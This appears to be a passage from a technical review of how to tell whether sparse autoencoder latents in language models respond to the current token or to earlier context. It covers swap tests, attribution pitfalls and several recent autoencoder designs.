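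The distance to the cutoff matters just as much when the cause is a source word. Suppose a TopK latent has a z of 3.5 and the strongest inactive latent has 3.4. Removing a word that contributes 0.2 can switch the latent off, though the word supplied only 6% of z. In Li's public TopK pairs, the cutoff was 6% to 15% of the largest pre-activation at the same position, so this mainly affects weakly active latents. Recording both z and the cutoff in every run shows whether a latent switched off because its own value fell or because another latent's value rose above it.

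The correction has two further limits. Calculating the corrected predictions for 48 interventions took 10.3 milliseconds on an A100 graphics processor, while rerunning the model took 2.9, so rerunning the model is better when there are only a few top-ranked words to check. The correction also made predictions of the model's output less accurate. On subject-verb agreement, the average error was 0.285 with the correction, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

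### An early comparison on GPT-2 Small

Researchers had checked gradient-based graphs against ablations before these studies. In a LessWrong post, a researcher who signs as David describes a reimplementation of the *Sparse Feature Circuits* algorithm for GPT-2 Small. As a sanity check, his team compared its graph for the prompt "Copyright (C" with one they had built earlier by ablating latents. Both graphs contained a chain of latents for words starting with C. The check covered only one prompt, included no measure of overall agreement, and concerned the effects of latents on one another and on the output.

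The team's main conclusion was negative. The most influential latent seemed to match the model's next word in only two of five prompts, and the latents feeding into those two were hard to interpret. This result concerns how much the graphs explain and doesn't show that the gradients were inaccurate. A correct attribution to source words could be just as unhelpful if the words have no obvious connection.

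### When the tests disagree

The table lists common disagreements between the tests for a single latent and text, along with the most likely cause of each. We should confirm the cause with the next test before relying on either result.

| Disagreement | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High gradient score, but replacing the word barely changes z | The slope is steep only near the original text, or the replacement carries the same meaning | Move the embedding towards the replacement in steps, then try a replacement with a different meaning |
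| Replacing the word changes z, but its gradient score is near zero | Saturation or normalisation, or the replacement itself suppresses the latent | Try a second replacement, then use integrated gradients with that replacement as the baseline |
| The latent fires on a short suffix, but replacing an earlier word in the full text lowers z | Truncation also removed a word that was suppressing the latent | Replace the whole earlier part with neutral text, then restore its words one at a time |
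| Truncation silences the latent, but deleting any one of the removed words doesn't | Several words supply the same information, the cause is spread out, or the shorter text starts abnormally | Replace the removed part with neutral text of the same length, then test groups of words |
| Filler in place of a word lowers z, but deleting the word doesn't | After deletion, attention moves to other words that activate the latent | Freeze the attention weights and remove only what the word supplies |
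| The latent switches off, but z barely falls | z was close to the threshold or the TopK cutoff | Compare z with the threshold or cutoff in both runs |

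## Deciding whether a latent responds to the current token or to earlier context

The methods so far each explain one activation in one text. A latent may fire on "bank" for different reasons in different texts, so describing the latent itself requires a sample of its activations. The most direct test is to change the current token and the earlier context separately, then together.

### The two-by-two swap test

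For each example in the sample, we measure z at the target position four times:

1. with the original text (z₁)
2. with the current token swapped and the context kept (z₂)
3. with the context swapped and the current token kept (z₃)
4. with both swapped (z₄)

In "muddy river bank", with neutral words as replacements, the values are:

| | Context kept | Context swapped |
|---|---|---|
| "Bank" kept | 3.5 | −1.0 |
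| "Bank" swapped | 2.5 | −2.0 |

Swapping the context lowers z by 4.5 whether or not "bank" is there. Swapping "bank" lowers z by 1.0 in either context. The two effects simply add up, so their interaction is zero:

interaction = z₁ − z₂ − z₃ + z₄ = 3.5 − 2.5 − (−1.0) + (−2.0) = 0

The context accounts for 4.5 of the total change of 5.5, or 82%, and z is still 2.5 without "bank". In this text the latent tracks context, even though it fires on "bank".

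The interaction changes if we calculate it from the activation, because ReLU turns the two negative values into zeros. This leaves 3.5, 2.5, 0 and 0, and the interaction becomes 1.0. "Bank" adds 1.0 to z in both contexts, but in the swapped context z stays below zero, so the activation is zero with or without the word. As a result, "bank" seems to matter only in passages about rivers. A JumpReLU threshold of 3.0 would leave only the first value and raise the interaction to 3.5, which is what we would expect from a latent that fires only when both the word and the river context are present. We should therefore calculate the effects from z and use the activation only to record whether the latent fires.

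If the interaction in z is not zero, each effect has two values, one for each state of the other factor, and we can report their average. The average token effect and the average context effect are the Shapley values of the token and the context, and they always add up to z₁ − z₄.

### Sampling the activations

Top examples are a poor sample for this test because they leave out weaker activations, which Kissane and colleagues found had more mixed sources. A random sample would include too few strong activations, since most latents fire weakly far more often than strongly. A reasonable compromise is to divide the range from the threshold to the highest activation into five equal bands and draw ten examples from each, all from different documents. The results for each band should be kept separate.

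The replacement context needs the same number of tokens as the original, so that the current token keeps its position. We can take it from another document that contains the same token at about the same position, such as a news story with "bank" in it. We should draw these documents at random from all the texts that contain the word, because choosing only texts where the latent doesn't activate on "bank" would guarantee a context effect before we run the test.

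We should also decide in advance how much text to treat as the current token. A latent for a family of lizards might fire on the last piece of "Gekkonidae". If we swap only that piece, the rest of the word counts as context, and a latent that simply detects the word looks as if it depends on earlier text. Swapping the whole word avoids this.

With five replacement tokens and five replacement contexts, plus the originals, each example has 36 combinations. We can run the model once on each of the six contexts, store the attention keys and values, and reuse them to process only the last position for each of the six tokens. Fifty examples then take 300 full passes and 1,800 single-token passes.

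### Mixed outcomes

Here are four invented latents that all have a z of 3.5 on "bank" in the same text:

| What the latent responds to | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | z₄ | Token effect | Context effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "bank" | 3.5 | −1.5 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A passage about a river | 3.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| "Bank" in the sense of a riverbank | 3.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
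| Either the word or the passage | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 2.75 | 2.75 | −4.5 |

The first two latents are easy to classify. The last two have nearly equal token and context effects but opposite interactions, so they would look like the same kind from the averages alone.

The riverbank latent responds to **a token interpreted in context**. Induction latents probably belong here too, because they depend on earlier text but should not stay active when the current token changes. In the case of the latent for a coming "board", the attention head finds the earlier "board" by matching the current "black" with the earlier one. Swapping the second "black" should therefore deactivate the latent just as surely as removing "board" would. Direct feature attribution makes this latent look like a context-tracking latent because it credits the activation to the earlier "board".

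A large context effect can also come from a nearby phrase. To check, we keep the last few words and replace everything before them. The minimal context from a truncation test is a convenient choice for the words to keep. If z barely changes, the latent responds to a short phrase such as "muddy river bank", and calling it a topic latent would be an overstatement.

If a latent responds to **a topic held over a passage**, z should persist when we keep the distant text but replace the nearby words and the current token. We try several kinds of current token, including commas and words like "the". A latent that still fires on "the" after ten neutral words depends on information that attention brought from further back.

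The context share is the context effect divided by the sum of the token and context effects, and it makes sense only when neither effect is negative. The share can vary from text to text for the same latent, just as the "climate change" latent behaved differently from word to word. If it were 10% in half of the sample and 90% in the other half, the average of 50% would describe neither half. I would call a latent token-responding or context-tracking only if the corresponding effect makes up at least 80% of the total change in most examples in every band. Otherwise, I would report the distribution of shares. The 80% threshold is a convention, and the running example barely meets it.

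### Where a latent fires and what it depends on

A quicker way to classify latents is to look at how their activations spread over the text. Graham and colleagues grade the 205 latents in their ContextBench collection by how many tokens activate them, how varied those tokens are, and how local the activation is. Local latents fire sharply on single tokens, while a global latent's activation can extend over a whole paragraph. Each property has three levels, which gives 27 combinations, and the team found at least two latents for each combination.

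These grades are useful for choosing a varied set of latents. They don't identify the source of an activation, because spread and source can combine in any way:

| | Fires on a single token | Fires across a passage |
|---|---|---|
| The current token is the cause | A latent for the word "bank" | A latent that each French word activates |
| Earlier text is the cause | A latent for a coming "board" | A latent for the topic of the passage |

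Graham and colleagues give a latent for the French language as an example of a global latent, but it may well fire throughout a French paragraph because every word is French. Putting an English name into the French paragraph, or a French word into an English paragraph, would test this. The variety of the activating tokens doesn't settle the question either, since the riverbank latent fires on only one word but still depends on context.

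Mistaking the token where a latent fires for the token that made it fire can affect a method's results. If a latent fires on "bank" because of an earlier "river", Graham and colleagues' diffusion-assisted search would freeze "bank", where the activation is highest, and might rewrite "river". This won't necessarily ruin the result, because later steps could put "river" back and the search also freezes some tokens at random. Ranking tokens by gradient times activation would be a better way to choose which ones to freeze.

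Gaps in the activation are equally unreliable. A sparse autoencoder restricts how many latents are active, either by fixing their number or by penalizing each activation. A latent for "this passage is in French" is subject to this restriction at every token, so it fires where it improves the reconstruction enough and stays off where a more specific latent is more useful. It therefore flickers on and off even though the whole passage is in French. Der and colleagues observe that latents for concepts in ordinary autoencoders commonly fire at scattered positions.

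Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Priors in Time*. Suppose the model's vectors near some point vary in at least K independent directions, and the autoencoder may use only K latents for each vector. To reconstruct the vectors accurately, it must use different sets of latents for some that are very close together. They also estimated how many directions the vectors occupy and found that the number grows steadily through a text, so flickering may be worse later in a long document.

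We can check for flicker by plotting z between the firings. If it stays just below the threshold, the information is still there. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* measures something similar for many latents at once, using the projection p of the model's vector onto the latent's decoder direction. The persistence after τ tokens is

R(τ) = (average p at τ tokens after a firing − overall average p) ÷ (average p at a firing − overall average p)

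If p averages 0.2 overall, 5.2 when the latent fires and 2.7 ten tokens later, R(10) is 0.5. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, persistence faded more slowly in natural documents than in a control made of sentences from different documents. This shows that the signal often outlasts the firing and that its persistence depends on the document being continuous. But attention may not have carried the signal forward, because natural documents also repeat related words, and each new "stream" or "water" could by itself renew the signal of a river latent.

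### How many latents a few tokens can activate

*Tokenized SAEs* contains the broadest test of whether latents respond to single tokens and short phrases. It estimates that, in a widely used set of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, 35% to 45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. In layer 8, a minority of latents responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. The paper reports that these latents had more interesting meanings on inspection.

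The team blames the training data. Short sequences such as "of the" occur millions of times more often than an arbitrary sequence, so an autoencoder can lower its average error a great deal by memorising them. To reduce this incentive, the researchers added a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The decoder's output becomes

x̂ = decoder output + table entry for the current token

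The table starts with the vectors the model produces when given each token alone after the beginning-of-text token. The latents then supply only what the table can't. After training, fewer than 5% of them responded strongly to any single token. In a blind test of 20 latents per autoencoder, the average complexity score for TopK autoencoders rose from 1.7 to 3.0, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The team acknowledges that the sample is small.

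Running a token alone gives a version of the swap test's z₃, with the token kept and its context removed. This shows that a token is sufficient to activate a latent, but not that tokens cause most of the latent's activations in real text, since the "climate change" latent would pass too. The 76% of layer-8 latents that a single token can activate is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of token-responding latents than to an estimate of it.

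*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* covers 3.9 million latents in six models and gives a far smaller number, because it uses a far stricter definition. It takes the 20 strongest activating tokens of each latent and applies three criteria:

- The strongest activation is at least 30% higher than the second strongest, measured as a share of the strongest.
- At least 60% of the 20 places belong to one word and its variants.
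- The word is a complete word rather than a fragment.

In GPT-2 Small, 364 latents met all three criteria, and 91% of them were in layer 0. This makes sense, since later layers have more opportunity to mix in earlier text. The paper reports a prevalence of 1.48%, which divides the total for all 12 layers by the number of latents in one layer. As a share of all 294,912 latents, the prevalence is about 0.12%. Dropping only the complete-word criterion raises the count to 4,227.

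By the paper's measure, the prevalence was 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B, 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B and close to zero in two models with Llama Scope autoencoders. The near-zero results may reflect the detection method more than the latents. The researchers explain that converting these autoencoders from TopK to JumpReLU changed the distribution of activations. When they instead compared decoder directions with token embeddings, they found 2,872 candidates in Llama-3.1-8B, each of which fired on its expected token at least once.

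Neither detection method changes the context, so both would count the riverbank latent as a single-token latent if all its strongest activations were on "bank", even though "bank" alone can't activate it. The low numbers show that latents for exactly one word are rare in these dictionaries, but a large majority of latents could still respond mainly to current tokens of some kind.

### Supposed reasoning latents

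Researchers often look for latents that are more active in step-by-step reasoning than in other text, and call them reasoning latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests this label on the top 100 such latents in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the latents became active when the team inserted a few of each latent's top-activating tokens into text that contained no reasoning.

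The insertions took several forms. The team put three tokens at the start of the text, spread them through it or replaced random words with them. It also inserted two pairs of tokens, one group of three, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them. It then classified each latent by the largest effect from any of these strategies:

| Cohen's d | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Token-driven |
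| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven |
| Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | Context-dependent |

(The first three labels also require statistical significance.)

Taking the largest of several effects favours the token-driven label. A latent that responds to a token together with its usual preceding words can also get this label, though it would count as a phrase latent in the swap test. The remaining latents are labelled "context-dependent", which means only that these insertions had little effect on them. The test never keeps the context fixed while changing the token.

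The team also used a language model to test the remaining latents. The model wrote texts without reasoning that activated them, and paraphrased reasoning texts in ways that kept the meaning but suppressed them. Both results suggest that these latents respond to wording, and none met the team's criteria for tracking reasoning itself. However, a paraphrase changes the current token and the context together, so it can't show whether a latent responds to a particular word or to a longer phrase.

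A simple mathematical model in the paper offers a reason. Suppose the vector for a piece of reasoning has two parts: a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a varied part of strength b, spread over n directions because people can express the same step in many ways. An autoencoder with sparsity penalty λ shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. The cue is one large component and mostly survives. The varied part consists of many small ones, and the share of its squared size that survives is on average at most

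√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) ÷ u, where u = λ√n ÷ (2b)

With λ = 0.5b, the limit is 48% for 16 directions and 1.4% for 100. The paper offers this calculation as motivation rather than a description of real training, since it assumes that the autoencoder already has a perfect set of directions.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give two examples of the same problem. "Please wait by the entrance" contains the cue "wait" without any change of plan, and a speaker can abandon a blocked route for another without saying "wait". They also sampled 1,000 latents at random from an ordinary autoencoder for Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They counted a latent as high-level if at least six strong examples out of ten shared a stable meaning or function that no simple rule about words or punctuation could explain. 17.2% passed, compared with 34.8% for an autoencoder trained on averages over stretches of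 32 to 512 tokens, a shorter-range relative of the turn-averaged design.

### Dense latents that follow the subject

Some context-dependent latents have no fixed meaning to label. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* studies latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Many of them form antipodal pairs, in which two latents have almost exactly opposite directions and together represent both directions along one line in the model's vector space.

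In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, some of these latents stay active over long stretches of text, and the active member of the pair often changes when the subject does. A pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers suggest that the direction might act as a register that marks which of the text's subjects is active.

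They tested this by steering the model's vectors towards one latent or the other while the model continued a text. A language model judge decided which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These numbers cover 11 pairs the team selected because steering worked well on them. The team also can't rule out that each latent has one general meaning that is too abstract for the judge to recognise.

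This experiment measures how the latents affect the output and doesn't trace their activations to source tokens. The swap test could trace them, but its average would be misleading for such a latent because each replacement context has its own subjects. Suppose z is 3.0 in the original text and five replacement contexts give 3.2, −2.8, 2.9, −3.1 and −3.0. The average is about −0.6, and another five documents might give an average near 3 or −3. The individual values are more informative because they form two clusters, one near 3 and one near −3. If z stays in the same cluster when we swap the current token within each context, the latent responds to the context.

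The paper also uses "context-tracking" in a different sense, for latents that measure a token's distance from the start of the text. Keeping the replacement context the same length as the original prevents those latents from showing a false context effect.

### Autoencoders that separate context from the current token

Another approach is to build the distinction into the autoencoder, so that some latents represent lasting information and the rest represent details of each token. In the temporal autoencoders of Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, 20% of the latents form a high-level group. The training loss rewards these latents for having similar activations on adjacent tokens and different ones in other texts. If h_i is the group's activation vector at a token in text i, h_i′ is the vector at the token just before it, and s is cosine similarity,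 the added loss for that text is

−log [exp(s(h_i, h_i′)) ÷ Σ_j exp(s(h_i, h_j′))]

where j runs over all the texts in the batch. A second term does the same with the two tokens exchanged. The comparison with other texts stops the group from settling on a constant output. The low-level latents have no such requirement and reconstruct whatever the high-level ones leave out.

In Gemma-2-2B, this hardly affected reconstruction, and the high-level latents changed less from token to token than the low-level ones (0.10 against 0.15 on the paper's scale). Because the loss rewards that stability, the result isn't independent evidence. Tests with probes, simple classifiers trained on the latents, are more informative. The temporal autoencoder was better than ordinary ones at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of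 speech. When the researchers compared each token with a random one from the preceding 25 instead of its immediate neighbour, accuracy in Pythia-160M rose by 11 percentage points on the question task and fell by 10 on parts of speech.

Bhalla and colleagues also joined unrelated texts, including a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin and an article about *Animal Farm*. This resembles a swap, since after each join the current tokens are new but the old context is still available. Most of the strongest latents changed quickly at the joins, but some kept firing in the next text, which makes them good candidates for context-tracking latents. The latents that switched off are harder to classify, because they could depend on the current token or on the last few words. Adding a neutral sentence after the join would separate these possibilities.

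The method of Lubana and colleagues, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each vector x_t into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer inside the autoencoder calculates the predictable part as a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and a sparse autoencoder then encodes what remains. This sounds like the difference between context and token, but prediction and causation can come apart:

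- After "muddy river", the word "bank" is easy to predict. Information about "bank" can end up in the predictable part, even though in the real run the current token supplied it and swapping that token would remove it.
- The attention layer uses x_t itself to decide which earlier positions to read. Changing the current token can therefore change the predictable part.
- Context that a single attention layer fails to predict ends up in the novel part, although earlier text caused it.

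Each part's share also depends on how it is measured. On web text, the predictable part accounts for 80.5% of the reconstruction's size but explains only 17% of the variance, while the novel part accounts for 19.5% of the size and explains 66% of the variance. One likely reason is that any component shared by all the vectors is easy to predict and adds to their size but not to their variance. The balance also shifts during training. Both parts are fitted to the same vectors, so one can grow at the other's expense, and in a late layer of a Llama model the novel part eventually became dominant.

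Other evidence does support a split between slow and fast information. The team separated the model's vectors into slowly and quickly changing components and compared them with the codes, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow component and 0.18 with the fast one, while the novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.36 and 0.54. But slow change is a kind of spread across tokens, and a run of French words would produce it too.

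Interventions have tested the split much less. Lubana and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B long random walks over a small network of words, where only the context determines which word can follow which. Replacing the last token's predictable code with that of another word changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine words, and no other code had this effect. The result is modest and concerns only the model's output, and they leave systematic interventions to future work. They also wrote 50 pairs of sentences such as "The old man the boat" and "The sailors man the boat", which keep "man" and change the word before it. These pairs would make a good context swap, but the team compared the codes of different phrases within each sentence, not the code for "man" across the pair.

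Wang and colleagues report a result less favourable to temporal autoencoders. They removed cue words from reasoning texts and tried to detect backtracking from the latents. The temporal autoencoder and an ordinary one each detected under 5% of the cases, while the autoencoder trained on averaged stretches detected 66%. At least for this task, encouraging latents to be smooth did not stop them from depending on particular words. The team tested only one model and was promoting its own alternative.

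*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* avoids choosing the groups in advance. Each latent learns a coefficient λ between 0 and 1 and keeps a running state:

state now = λ × previous state + (1 − λ) × new activation

At λ = 0.99, the state takes about 69 tokens to halve. For most latents, the state decays quickly after training, and only a few persist for long, so the 20% that Bhalla and colleagues reserve for lasting information may be more than is needed. For these persistent latents, we have to run the swap test on the new activation rather than the state. At λ = 0.99, swapping the current token changes the state by only 1% of the change in the new activation, so the state would seem to track context even if every activation came from a single word.

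The same test would check the other two designs. In temporal autoencoders, the high-level latents should have larger context shares than the low-level ones in the same texts. In Temporal Feature Analysis, swapping the current token should barely change the predictable code, and swapping the context should barely change the novel code.
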